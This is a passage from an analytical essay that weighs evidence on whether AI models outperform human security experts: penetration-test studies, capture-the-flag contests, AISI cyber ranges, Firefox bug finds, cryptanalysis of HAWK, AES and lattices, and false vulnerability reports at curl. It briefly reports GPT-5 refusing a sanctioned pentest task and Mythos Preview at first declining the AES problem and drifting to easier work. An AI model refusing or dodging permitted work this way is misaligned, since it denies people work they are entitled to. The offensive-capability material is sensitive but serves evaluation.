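| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 only | 7 | 11 | 55% | 29 | 24.2 | 53.2 |
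| Codex, GPT-5 | 11 | 7 | 57% | 26 | 12.6 | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 13 | 3 | 100% | 13 | 12.4 | 25.4 |
| CyAgent, Claude Sonnet 4 | 14 | 7 | 57% | 13 | 10.6 | 23.6 |
| CyAgent, GPT-5 | 15 | 5 | 80% | 12 | 7.4 | 19.4 |

The version of ARTEMIS that came second used five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google to direct the work, and Claude Sonnet 4 to carry it out. Nine of its eleven reports were valid. The version that used GPT-5 for everything also submitted eleven reports, but only six were valid, and it came seventh.

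A different scoring rule would have changed the better version's rank slightly. By number of valid flaws, it comes third, behind two professionals who found 13 each. Its lead over the next professional was 5.2 points, less than the severity points for one critical flaw. The formula also does not penalize false reports, and that professional made none.

An agent that outscores 90% of professionals counts as "Expert" on the Levels of AGI scale. This agent outscored nine of ten, but ten people are too few to establish that it would outscore 90% of the profession. An agent that could outscore only 60% of the profession would still beat at least nine of ten randomly chosen professionals about 5% of the time. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their sample is too small for meaningful statistical tests. The result is reasonable evidence that the agent did better than a typical professional over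 ten hours. It doesn't support the claim about the best individual, because one professional beat the agent, although that person had explored the university's public systems before receiving a virtual machine.

The agent also fell far short of matching a team. Together, the professionals found 49 different flaws, most of which only one or two people found. They worked up to a hundred hours in total, while only the first ten hours of ARTEMIS's run counted. But ARTEMIS had nearly three subordinate agents working at a time on average, and eight at its peak. The professionals also worked without coordinating, whereas a real team could have divided up the machines and wasted less time on flaws that a colleague had already reported.

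### What the agents cost

The version of the agent that came second in the study cost $59 an hour, about the same as an average American penetration tester. The version that cost $18 an hour came seventh. A hurried reader of the study's abstract could confuse the two, because it mentions the second place and then, two sentences later, compares a cost of $18 an hour with $60 for a professional.

At those rates, over ten hours, the cheap version cost about $30 per valid flaw and the better version about $66. The average professional found about seven valid flaws, which works out at $87 each at $60 an hour. The winning professional found 13, or $46 each at the same wage, which is less than the agent that came second cost per flaw, though the best professional would presumably charge more than the average wage. These figures exclude the overheads of employing people and the cost of the research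 staff who watched every agent session and could stop it at any moment.

The cheap version's results supported the claim about output per dollar, at least compared with the average professional. But five of its eleven reports were false, and someone would still have had to weed them out.

### Flaws that only one side found

Both versions of ARTEMIS exploited a flaw that all ten professionals missed. The flaw was in an old server's remote-management page, which used encryption so outdated that modern browsers wouldn't load it. The professionals gave up when their browsers failed. ARTEMIS works through typed commands, so it didn't need a browser to exploit the flaw.

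This did not require superhuman ability. Six of the professionals had found the same vulnerability in a newer server whose page loaded normally, so they had the necessary knowledge. Any of them could probably have reached the old server with ordinary tools. But they had 8,000 machines to examine, and one whose page wouldn't load must have looked like a poor use of time.

The reverse happened on the Windows machines that eight of the ten professionals took control of, where ARTEMIS struggled with a graphical interface and reported only minor flaws there. The lack of a browser also led to false reports. After a failed login, a web server sent the agent back to the login page with a code meaning the page had loaded successfully, and the agent took this to mean it had logged in. A person would have seen the login form again and realized the login had failed. Lin and colleagues expect agents that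 can operate a screen to overcome many of these problems. If they are right, some of the gap between agents and people in this study came from the agents' tools and had little to do with security skill.

The test was also easier than a real intrusion. The university's IT staff knew about it and approved suspicious actions they would otherwise have blocked. This may have helped the agents more than the professionals, because probing several machines at once is conspicuous. The professionals had up to ten hours of active work within four days, whereas penetration tests usually last one or two weeks. More time might have let the best of them build on their early findings, which they tended to do more than ARTEMIS did. The researchers had also built the agent that did best, and OpenAI gave the project an unrestricted gift.

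### Students against agents

A second comparison used weaker human opponents. Tang, Janis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human-AI Collaboration in Cybersecurity Competitions*, ran a 24-hour capture-the-flag contest at a university and gave the same 17 puzzles to agents. The puzzles were new, so no solutions could have been in the training data. Of the 95 contestants, 41 joined the study; most of these 41 were undergraduates, and 17 had never entered such a contest.

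The researchers tested twelve combinations of four scaffolds and three Claude models. Each combination had up to three attempts at a puzzle, with a bigger budget each time. The best combination was a company's proprietary scaffold with Claude Sonnet 4.5. It solved 12 puzzles and scored 4,900 points, which would have placed it second among the human teams. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, would have come third with the same model.

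Doing better than undergraduates doesn't show that a model is better than a typical professional, and one student team still beat every agent. Students in the contest could use the same Claude models through a chat assistant, so the agents were competing partly against people with AI help. Tang and colleagues found that the students often held the models back by writing vague requests and leaving out details the models needed. Some of the least experienced students repeatedly asked for the whole answer. For many beginners, a model working alone may be more effective than the same model under their direction.

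Tang and colleagues also report that the best agent took about four hours of running time, roughly a fifth of what people needed. This comparison overstates the agent's speed, because the people's times came from the contest clock, which kept running during meals and sleep. The four hours also probably leave out much of the time the agent spent on failures, since the paper's average times for it add up to nearly 15 hours over all 17 puzzles. Claude Code was both fast and cheap. It solved 11 puzzles, and its average times add up to about four hours, at a cost of about $57 in tokens.

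The best result came from an agent with human help. The developers of the proprietary scaffold went back to the five puzzles the agent had failed and gave it occasional advice. It solved two more, which raised its score to 5,700, enough to have won the contest. One of the two was a program that needed a graphical display, and the agent had used up its budget trying to run it without one. A person told it to stop and read the code instead. This isn't a fair win, because the developers weren't competing against the clock, but they intervened only a few times.

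### How much depends on the scaffold

Lin and colleagues tested GPT-5 in five scaffolds on the university network. In ARTEMIS it came seventh, ahead of half the professionals. In Codex it beat two of them, and in CyAgent it came last. It found nothing in the remaining two, because one scaffold stalled while exploring the network and GPT-5 refused the task in the other. Someone who tested only CyAgent would have concluded that GPT-5 was worse than every professional in the study.

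Scores in the contest varied similarly by scaffold, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 solving 12, 11, 7 or 3 of the 17 puzzles. The two better scaffolds let the model install any tools and type commands freely, while the other two restricted it to a fixed set of tools or to unfamiliar versions of common ones. The lowest score came from the research scaffold that Lin and colleagues call CyAgent, which did badly in both studies.

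A good scaffold can't make up for a weak model, however. With Claude Haiku 3.5, an older and cheaper model, three of the four scaffolds solved three puzzles each and the other solved one. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model limits how well an agent can do, and the scaffold determines how close the agent gets to that limit.

This makes a poor score hard to interpret, because it may reflect the scaffold more than the model. A good score is easier to interpret, but only if the researchers chose the scaffold in advance. If they run twelve combinations and report the best, some of that combination's lead is probably luck. Luck could also explain part of the gap between the two versions of ARTEMIS, since each ran only once. Lin and colleagues attribute the gap to the models' knowledge of security, but the versions also differed in how many models directed the work.

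### "Hundreds of times faster"

The largest claims about speed come from *Towards Cybersecurity Superintelligence* (Mayoral-Vilches, Rass and colleagues, 2026). The paper is about Cybersecurity AI (CAI), a scaffold made by the Spanish company Alias Robotics, where 15 of the paper's 17 authors work. Its main figures come from an earlier paper, *CAI* (2025), which compares the scaffold with people on 54 capture-the-flag puzzles.

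| Type of puzzle | CAI's total time | People's total time | People's time divided by CAI's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forensics (recovering evidence from files) | 7 minutes | 4 days 16 hours | 938 |
| Reverse engineering (working out how a program works without its source code) | 9 minutes | 4 days 20 hours | 774 |
| Robotics | 7 minutes | 3 days 12 hours | 741 |
| Websites | 9 minutes | 8 hours 41 minutes | 56 |
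| Miscellaneous | 28 minutes | 10 hours 39 minutes | 23 |
| Exploitation | 27 hours 36 minutes | 21 hours 30 minutes | 0.77 |
| Cryptography | 2 hours 39 minutes | 1 hour 15 minutes | 0.47 |
| All | 31 hours 15 minutes | 14 days 19 hours | 11 |

A figure below 1 means CAI was slower. It took longer than people on exploitation and cryptography. It also took about one and a half times as long as people on puzzles at the hardest level, "insane".

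The human times are those of the fastest person on each puzzle, but some of them probably include nights, breaks and work on other puzzles. The robotics total is exactly 84 hours, which looks more like a span of days than time spent working. Puzzles rated "very easy" took people almost ten days in total, while those rated "hard" took less than ten hours. Even if all 54 puzzles had been very easy, the fastest times would average more than four hours per puzzle.

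The cost comparison has the same problem, because it prices every one of those hours at about $49. It therefore estimates that the people's time cost $17,218, which makes CAI, with $109 in model fees, appear 156 times cheaper.

Forensics, reverse engineering and robotics make up 88% of the people's time. Without those three categories, people took 42 hours and CAI took 31, so CAI's advantage falls from 11 times to about 1.4 times.

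CAI also had some help. For each puzzle, the researchers used the best result from any combination of model and agent design, and people could intervene during the runs. The 2026 paper describes CAI as working "without human intervention", but the original paper treats human involvement as central to the design and reports that it significantly improved success rates. But CAI had to stop after 100 exchanges with the model, while people had no limit.

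The university contest showed a different pattern across categories. Reverse engineering was one of CAI's best categories, but the only one in which Tang and colleagues' agents did worse than people. Cryptography was CAI's worst, but four of the contest's twelve agents solved every cryptography puzzle. The sizes of these gaps are unreliable, because Tang and colleagues print the same figure, 10.47 percentage points, for three categories. The contest used newer models and different puzzles. A list of what models are good and bad at can evidently go out of date within a year.

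Contest placings are better evidence than the speed ratios, since every team worked to the same deadline. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report that CAI came sixth among more than 1,200 teams in a contest on industrial systems, and reached a peak of 22nd among 8,129 in another. These are excellent results against a mixed field, though some human teams still ranked higher. CAI's most prominent win in the paper, with a $50,000 prize, was in Neurogrid. Tang and colleagues describe Neurogrid as an AI-only contest, so the win can't show that CAI outperforms people.

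Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues don't think speed alone makes a system superintelligent. They write that a system that matched experts at 3,600 times their speed would still be reasoning at a human level. To improve the reasoning, they added a scaffold component that maps possible attacks, calculates the strongest strategies for attacker and defender, and passes advice to the model. They report that it raised the success rate from 20% to 43% in 44 tests on cyber ranges. If that result holds up, it is another case of the scaffold making a large difference, but the tests didn't compare the agent with people. CAI's puzzle times therefore support the claim that it produces more per dollar than people on some kinds of puzzle, though probably by a far smaller margin than the headline ratios.

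### What a time horizon measures

Recruiting professionals for every new model would be slow and expensive. Instead, evaluators measure once how long each task takes a skilled person, then give the same tasks to each new model. A model's time horizon is the task length at which its success rate falls to a chosen level.

Suppose a model succeeds on 95% of tasks that take a person ten minutes, 80% of those that take an hour and 30% of those that take eight hours. Its time horizon is one hour at 80% success and between one and eight hours at 50%. Both horizons are measured in the person's time, and the model itself may need only a few minutes.

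In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI used this method on self-contained tasks such as reverse engineering and attacking websites. It timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. With 2.5 million tokens per task, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that horizons were doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months, and leaving out any one model kept it between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Results at the time from METR, a research non-profit that measures horizons on general software tasks, implied a doubling time of 4.2 months.

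By May, the tasks had become too easy. Claude Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest ones, which take an expert up to 12 hours, on every attempt, even with the token limit. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit. Without the limit, models succeeded too often for AISI to calculate a horizon, so it kept the limit to allow comparisons. The published horizons therefore understate what the models can do.

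Even before that, the results for the longest tasks were uncertain. Only six tasks took eight hours or more, and AISI had timed few people on them. A different set of long tasks might have suited models better or worse, because models fail at some things people do quickly and easily do others that people find hard. Different experts would also have taken different amounts of time. AISI fitted its growth curve to a small number of models, too.

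A long time horizon alone also doesn't support calling a model superhuman in any of the five senses. The scale assumes that an expert finishes the task, so at its 80% horizon a model still fails one in five tasks that an expert is supposed to complete. The near-perfect scores are more impressive, because they put Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 at least level with a typical professional on self-contained tasks that take a long working day. They can't show whether the models outperform the best professionals, because both would pass the test.

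### Attacks on simulated networks

AISI's cyber ranges come closer to a real intrusion, since a model has to get through a whole network. One range, The Last Ones, is a 32-step attack on about 20 machines in four subnets. In May, a newer version of Mythos Preview completed it in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. That version of Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

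These were small networks with no defenders, and the model started with access to them. A professional would probably complete such a range more reliably than 3 times in 10, given enough time. Success there shows that a model can keep a long attack going, but not that it does so better than a professional, let alone on a defended network.

Newer models soon improved on these results. Epoch AI described Claude Mythos 5, released in June, as a modest improvement over Mythos Preview on cyber benchmarks. GPT-5.6 Sol did best on The Last Ones, ahead of Mythos 5, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*.

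AISI built harder ranges in consultation with the NCSC. The hardest, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to break into it every time. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had broken in without human help in every completed run.

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the range with the security firm SpecterOps. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, taking a median of 15.4 hours and costing a median of $168. Its fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, but took a median of 42.6 hours and cost a median of $429. According to AISI, the models formed hypotheses, ran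 experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which it had not seen in its ranges before. AISI's chief executive said the institute had expected the range to last much longer.

Twelve successes out of twelve would be unlikely if the true success rate were below about 78%, so the result wasn't a fluke. But AISI had switched off the safeguards that limit what the public version will do. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. The error makes the result harder to compare with an attack on a properly secured network, and because there were no defenders, we don't know how the model would cope if a clumsy step could get it thrown out.

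The result is strong evidence for the claim about output per dollar. At $60 an hour, $168 pays for less than three hours of a penetration tester's time, and AISI thinks an expert would need 20 hours even for the much easier Last Ones. The result also suggests a high level of skill, because specialists had tried to leave no way in and the models found one every time. But skilled penetration testers also break into networks that other specialists have secured. Showing that the models surpass the best testers would require those testers' results on Zero Energy under the same conditions.

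Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also reports a sharp increase in capability on the company's own tests, in which the model found a zero-day in a widely used database system and turned it into a working exploit.

If Lin and colleagues repeated their study today, the agents would almost certainly do much better than GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 did in 2025, and one might well beat the best professional. But professionals now use agents too, so a fair repeat would also need to include people working with agents. In the student contest, a few hints from a person raised an agent from second place to first.

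## Have models found what the best humans could not?

Most contests and timed tasks use problems that somebody has already solved, so they can't show whether a model can find what the best people could not. Software that experts have spent years checking for flaws, such as the Firefox browser, is a better test.

In April 2026, Mozilla released Firefox 150 with fixes for 271 vulnerabilities it had found with an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Its earlier work with Claude Opus 4.6 had led to fixes for 22. According to Mozilla, even one such bug in a well-defended program would have been a red alert in 2025.

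Mozilla judged the model "every bit as capable" as the world's best security researchers. It had seen no category or complexity of vulnerability that people can find and the model can't, but it had also seen no bug that an elite researcher couldn't have found.

Both can be true, because they concern what each side can find, not how much it finds in a given time. A bicycle and a car may be able to reach the same towns, but the car will visit far more of them in a day.

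If Mozilla is right about categories, there is no kind of flaw that experts can find and the model can't. The model may still miss individual flaws, since it can find some memory-handling errors and overlook others. Nobody has a full list of the flaws in Firefox, so Mozilla couldn't count the misses. Mozilla judged the model equal to the best researchers after years of studying their work. That experience is relevant, but Mozilla didn't test the model and the researchers on the same task.

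If Mozilla is right about individual bugs, the model is not superhuman in the strongest sense, at least on Firefox, because it did not get results that no human could reach. It could still outperform the best individual in equal time, or even the best team. Mozilla may also be underrating the model, because a flaw looks much easier to find once somebody has explained where it is.

The order of the searches also makes the 271 flaws hard to interpret. Mozilla had already fixed the flaws that its staff, outside researchers and fuzzers found. The model could then find only flaws that they had missed, but so could a new team of experts. A fairer comparison would use an old version of Firefox in which people have since found flaws, and count how many of those flaws a model finds. The model's training data would have to predate the reports of those flaws.

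Mozilla doesn't expect future models to discover flaws that people can't understand. Its programmers divide Firefox into modules so that people can reason about whether each part is correct, and the result is complex, "but not arbitrarily complex". This is a good reason to think that people will understand the flaws once they see them, but a weaker reason to think that they would have found them, especially flaws that arise between modules.

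Mozilla adds that code may not remain understandable to people as AI does more of the programming, and that the complexity of bugs could grow as fast as the ability to find them, or faster. Flaws that no human could find might then appear even if models got no better at finding them, because people could no longer follow the code.

### What a bug's age shows

When a flaw has sat in a popular program for twenty years, its age shows only that nobody found and reported it, not that people were unable to find it. Suppose one expert a year reads the relevant code, and each has a 5% chance of noticing the flaw. The chance that it goes unnoticed for twenty years is 0.95^20, or about 36%. With ten experts a year, the chance is 0.95^200, or about 1 in 28,500.

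A flaw can go unfound for years because hardly anybody looked or because it was extremely hard to see. We can't tell which without knowing how many capable people read the code, and few projects record that. If Ptacek is right that attention is scarce, the number is probably small for most software.

Experts can also miss problems they know enough to find. *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* (Heelan, 2025) describes testing OpenAI's o3 model on a flaw that Heelan had found by hand in the part of Linux that shares files over a network. One of the model's reports described a similar flaw he hadn't known about. Reading it, he realised that his proposed fix for the first flaw was inadequate because two connections can share one session. He already knew this and had used it to trigger an earlier vulnerability, but he hadn't thought of it when proposing the fix.

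The model was no more dependable than Heelan. Some of its reports on his original flaw made the same mistake about the repair, and others did not. It found that flaw in only 8 of 100 runs, and in 1 of 100 when Heelan gave it about four times as much code. The model found something that a very good researcher had missed, but he was clearly capable of finding it.

### Are the flaws that AI finds different?

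If models found kinds of flaws that people overlook, the difference might show up in public vulnerability records. *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (Mascellino, 2026) reports on a comparison published in September 2026 by Google's threat intelligence group, which tracks attackers. Of the vulnerabilities the group thought AI had probably found, 50% allowed remote code execution, compared with 26% of the others. Remote code execution lets an attacker run programs of their choice on somebody else's machine over a network, so it's among the most serious effects a flaw can have.

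Google also rated 58% of the probable AI finds as medium risk and 39% as low, compared with 28% and 69% of the other flaws. That leaves about 3% of each group for higher ratings. The AI finds were therefore more serious overall, but about as likely as the others to be among the most dangerous.

Google thinks much of the difference reflects where researchers point their agents, which is often at critical infrastructure. Suppose, as a made-up example, that 60% of flaws in network servers allow remote code execution and 20% of flaws in other software do. If 75% of the AI finds were in servers, 50% of all the AI finds would allow remote code execution. If only 15% of the other finds were in servers, 26% of those finds would. The choice of targets alone would then produce Google's two percentages, even if people and models were equally good at finding every kind of flaw.

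Other kinds of selection may matter too, since people often tell agents to look for serious flaws, and companies have more reason to credit their AI with an impressive discovery than with a trivial one. But uncredited finds could also hide a real difference. Google says public records undercount the flaws that AI finds, so some of them are in the comparison group. Monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, and if AI accounts for much of that rise, it may have found a large share of the flaws in the comparison group.

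### Looking for a new kind of bug

Finding a new class of bug would be more convincing evidence of superhuman ability than finding many serious bugs. In 2018, for example, researchers showed that processors can leak secrets when they predict what a program will do next, and other people then found a series of related flaws. Someone who only checked code against a list of known mistakes would not have discovered the first one.

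None of the bug-finding campaigns described so far appears to have produced anything comparable. The Firefox flaws were of kinds Mozilla already knew. The Java flaw that Calif found belongs to the same broad family as the old Ruby on Rails flaw, in which a program turns a stranger's text into live data.

Some of the flaws that models have found show that they can now do security work that only people used to do. In May 2026, The Next Web, a technology news site, described a flaw that a criminal group planned to use in a mass attack. Google's team discovered the plan in time. A model had found that the software enforced its login rules but also contained built-in exceptions that contradicted them. Fuzzers and scanners tend to miss logic flaws like this, but human reviewers have long looked for such contradictions.

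Vincenzo Iozzo, a security researcher, has asked whether vulnerability research has had its "AlphaGo moment". AlphaGo, a Google DeepMind program, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go, in 2016. One of its moves was so unusual that commentators first took it for a mistake. The match showed that the program could beat a champion under agreed rules and play well in a way that people had not.

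No leading vulnerability researcher has faced a model on the same code with the same time and tools and an agreed way to score the result, so the field has had no equivalent of AlphaGo's match. Mozilla's opinion is probably the closest substitute. No known software flaw is comparable to AlphaGo's strange move either, since by Mozilla's account an expert could have found every one of the Firefox bugs. There is a good case that 2026 brought an AlphaGo moment in the sense that models suddenly became able to compete with the best people. The better candidates for models showing experts something outside their own practice come from cryptography.

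### Attacks on mathematics

Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps data private and shows who sent a message. Mozilla's reason for expecting only flaws that people can understand doesn't apply to cryptography, because nobody designed the underlying mathematics to be easy to follow. Reading more also helps less, because the description of an encryption method is short and specialists have already read all of it. A new attack therefore usually requires a new idea.

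Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (July 2026) describes two attacks that Claude Mythos Preview found. One was on HAWK, a digital signature scheme that was being considered as a US standard. Its designers meant it to withstand quantum computers, which could break much of today's encryption if someone built a large enough one. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years.

HAWK relies on a *lattice*, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. Earlier research had proved that anyone who could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice could attack HAWK, but it had not shown whether HAWK's lattice had such a symmetry that was practical to find. Mythos Preview found one. For a small version of HAWK, this cut the expected work from 2^64 steps to 2^38, about 67 million times fewer. Larger versions are still impractical to attack, but they would need keys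 twice as long to provide the security their designers had promised. Longer keys would make HAWK less efficient, and efficiency was its main attraction.

The work took about 60 hours and cost around $100,000. The supervisor knew theoretical computer science but was not an expert on lattices, and mostly advised on organising the project. Two agents found the main idea, but one dropped it too early, while the other worked out how to use it.

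A cryptographer writing in the blog Cryptography Engineering (2026) thinks the attack contains no fundamentally new mathematics. On this view, the model applied well-known tools more thoroughly than anyone else had, which is roughly what we would expect from tirelessness and broad knowledge. HAWK was also fairly new. Léo Ducas, one of its designers, told Leiden University (2026) that the team wanted to explore "a completely new direction" and get people to test it seriously. HAWK had been under review for two years, a short time for an idea that few people had studied before.

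The other attack was on the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which protects data almost everywhere and has had far more scrutiny. AES scrambles data in repeated rounds, and researchers study it by attacking versions with fewer rounds. Mythos Preview improved the best attack on a version with 7 rounds instead of the full 10. One stage of earlier attacks required trying 256 possible values. The model devised a way to recognise matches without knowing which value was right, which it called the Möbius Bridge. This method needs extra calculation, but the model found other ways to save work, and the whole attack became 200 to 800 times faster.

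Nobody will ever run the attack on AES, because it takes 2^89 operations and the attacker must first persuade the victim to encrypt 2^105 chosen messages, according to the blog Cryptography Engineering. The blog describes the result as a small step beyond work from 2013, but one with an interesting technique. The attack on HAWK matters much more in practice, but the attack on AES may contain the more original idea.

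The AES work also shows that a tireless model won't necessarily attempt a hard problem or stay on it. At first the model declined to work on the problem, on the grounds that an improvement was impossible. It later drifted towards easy attacks and tried to switch to a different cipher. The researcher kept it on the problem with a few messages that offered encouragement but no mathematics. Three days and several hundred million tokens later, the model produced its main idea.

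Mythos Preview's other results varied widely. The best published attack on a weakened version of LEA, a cipher for small devices, needed 2^98 pairs of messages. The model's attack needed fewer than 2^30 messages and took less than an hour on a desktop computer. On SHA-1, a function that specialists have studied for decades, the model achieved less than a tenfold gain. One would expect this difference if attention were scarce in cryptography too, although LEA may have been easier to improve on.

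### The lattice results

In November 2026, Anthropic published a more surprising set of results about lattices. According to Martin (2026), in *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, an internal research version of Claude had produced four papers, one of which describes a new way for quantum computers to attack the mathematics behind two US standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The Lean proof-checking program can verify the proofs step by step.

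The attack applies to *structured* lattices, whose repeating patterns make encryption faster. It runs in quasi-polynomial time, meaning its work grows faster than any fixed power of the problem's size *n* but much more slowly than an exponential such as 2^*n*. A typical quasi-polynomial formula is *n*^(log₂ *n*). When *n* increases from 256 to 1,024, this formula grows from 2^64 steps to 2^100, while 2^*n* grows from 2^256 to 2^1024.

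These simple formulas leave out factors that make the real attack require an enormous amount of computation. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 cryptographers, calls this amount "galactic" in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), because even 2^1000 quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, would be far too few to break the smallest versions of the two standards. Previously known attacks would take vastly less work, and even those are far from feasible.

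The result is about how security grows as *n* gets larger, which is where the new attack gains its advantage. ML-KEM and ML-DSA keep *n* fixed at 256 and become stronger by using more components, so their stronger versions don't increase that advantage. CIRG still expects people to improve the attack soon, and says a key question is whether improvements will reduce the computation needed to break systems in use.

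The results left much of lattice cryptography unharmed or stronger. Anthropic found no better attack for ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice system, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices, which lack the patterns found in structured ones. The other three papers strengthen the theory behind unstructured lattices. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, said it remained confident in its standards, but urged organisations to adopt them faster and cryptographers to re-evaluate their projections. Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that Anthropic is somewhat less confident in the two standards over the long run.

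Specialists had been looking for attacks like this one. In 2025, researchers published a quasi-polynomial quantum algorithm for a related problem, though it didn't affect standard systems. In 2026, Daniel Simon announced a faster quantum algorithm for lattice problems, but by August three other researchers had proved that it could not do what he claimed (*Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems*, 2026). The model therefore found something that capable people had been looking for without success, which is better evidence of its ability than the age of a neglected bug.

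People might have been able to find the lattice attack themselves. Cryptography Engineering argues that too few people have ever studied the hard problems behind public-key encryption to be certain that no good attacks remain, and counts lattices among the less explored areas. People could also make sense of the result quickly. Several members of CIRG saw it on 16 November, and the panel published its assessment two weeks later, having used AI models to help estimate the cost. So far, the lattice attack is like the Firefox bugs in that experts understand it now that they have seen it.

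The public results may not be the strongest ones. In a joint statement, US agencies said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", though with no "immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). OpenAI and Anthropic said these weaknesses came up during tests of unreleased models (Chowdhary, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic*). Outsiders cannot judge how original the discoveries are without the details.

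### What the two traits leave out

Tirelessness and broad knowledge don't easily explain results like these. A model can't recall a proof that nobody has written. It can make many attempts, but on a problem that specialists have failed to solve, each attempt's chance of success depends on how well the model reasons.

The speed of the change also suggests that tirelessness and broad knowledge are not enough. Anthropic writes that a year before the July results, language models couldn't break even the most basic ciphers. Those older models didn't get tired either, and the published literature on AES, most of it many years old, was available to train them. If the two traits were enough, the older models should have broken at least the easy ciphers. Scaffolds and token budgets improved over the same year, so reasoning may not explain all of the improvement. But models did not become more tireless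 in 2026, and Ptacek, too, was counting on better models. In *Vulnerability Research Is Cooked*, he expected their improvement to come as "a step function".

A defender of the claim could answer that original research is a kind of search. The attack on HAWK combined an existing theorem with a symmetry that nobody had used, and a worker who knew every technique and never stopped would eventually find such combinations. Broad knowledge and tirelessness surely helped. The agents that attacked HAWK began with a long literature review, and the final AES attack took a billion tokens of output.

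But there are too many combinations of techniques to try them all. If an attack needs three of 1,000 known techniques, there are about 166 million possible combinations, and testing them at a dollar each would cost $166 million. Anthropic spent about $100,000 on each of its two attacks. Whatever the true numbers are, a search on that budget works only if the searcher can tell early which ideas deserve more effort. That ability is a large part of what people mean by insight, and fuzzers and vulnerability scanners have almost none of it.

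Models may therefore be, or become, superhuman at some security work because of how well they reason, a factor that the popular claim about tirelessness and broad knowledge leaves out. That would also weaken the objection that models know only published techniques, because a model that reasons well enough can work out some unpublished ones.

Models still reason unevenly. In July, the blog Cryptography Engineering compared working with them to wading in a pond where the bottom suddenly drops away, because a model can go from helpful to clueless within one problem. It said that models had not yet shown "truly groundbreaking intuition" against ciphers like AES, but that they were getting further before the drop. The lattice results followed four months later.

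The explanation affects which model is worth paying for. If the results came mainly from stamina and knowledge, a cheap model that has read the same papers should catch up when it gets enough runs. If they came mainly from reasoning, the money is better spent on a stronger model, as it was in the tests on Windows components. Giving a weaker model the same papers and the same $100,000 to attack HAWK would help settle the question, provided its training data didn't already contain the attack.

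## How much of what models report is right, and who checks it?

Suppose a program has 10,000 places where a flaw might be, and 1 in 100 has one. A model flags 90% of the real flaws and 5% of the harmless places. It therefore reports 90 real flaws and 495 false ones, so only about 15% of its 585 reports are right. Most of its reports are false, even though it classifies about 95% of the places correctly, because there are 99 harmless places for every flaw.

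A person with the same error rates would be wrong just as often, but if they had time to examine only 100 places, they would write about six reports, which a colleague could check in a day. At an hour each, checking the model's 585 reports would take more than 14 weeks of full-time work by a person who, unlike the model, gets tired.

Working without rest can also make a model's average report worse, because the model goes on to check places where flaws are less likely. Suppose half the flaws are in the 1,000 most likely places, where an expert short of time would look first, and about half of the model's reports from those places are right. In the other 9,000 places, the model finds just as many real flaws but raises more than nine times as many false alarms, so only about 9% of its reports from there are right.

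An automatic check can remove most of the false reports before anybody reads them. Suppose the model has to back up each report with a test that a computer can rerun, and it manages this for 80% of its true reports and 1% of its false ones. That leaves 72 true reports and about 5 false ones, so 94% are right, and a person reads 77 reports instead of 585. The check also discards reports of 18 real flaws that the model found but couldn't demonstrate.

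### How curl's reports changed

The best public record of this problem comes from curl, a program and code library for transferring data over networks, with an estimated 30 billion installations. Its founder and lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, has published figures on the vulnerability reports curl receives. In May 2025, Willison quoted him complaining that bad AI reports were in effect an attack on the project. Stenberg said curl had not yet received a valid security report made with AI's help.

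In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), curl's lead developer Daniel Stenberg wrote that about 20% of the security reports curl had received that year, as of July, were "AI slop", and that only about 5% of all reports were genuine vulnerabilities. AI was only partly to blame, because people were also sending more bad reports of their own. Each report occupied three or four members of the seven-person security team for half an hour to three hours each, and some members had perhaps three hours a week for curl. With about one report in 20 genuine, the team spent between 30 and 240 person-hours for every genuine vulnerability.

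Good AI-assisted reports began to arrive while Stenberg was still complaining about the bad ones. In August 2025, Google's Big Sleep team sent the first accurate one he knew of, according to his blog, daniel.haxx.se. A month later, the researcher Joshua Rogers sent a list of more than 200 suspected problems, mostly from an AI code analyser called ZeroPath, which led to about 50 fixes. Some of the other items were false, but many were minor problems that Stenberg's team didn't think worth fixing. In December, Stenberg (2025), in *[Daniel's week] December 13, 2025* reported two pieces of obvious slop among the week's six reports, though AI tools had found all three vulnerabilities then awaiting publication.

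The project stopped paying for vulnerability reports on 1 February 2026, and in a talk that day Stenberg still described AI tools as a mixed blessing (Brockmeier, 2026, *Open source security in spite of AI*). The reports were much better from March. By April, 15 to 16% of them were confirmed vulnerabilities, slightly above the rate before AI reports became common, and reports were arriving about twice as fast as in 2025.

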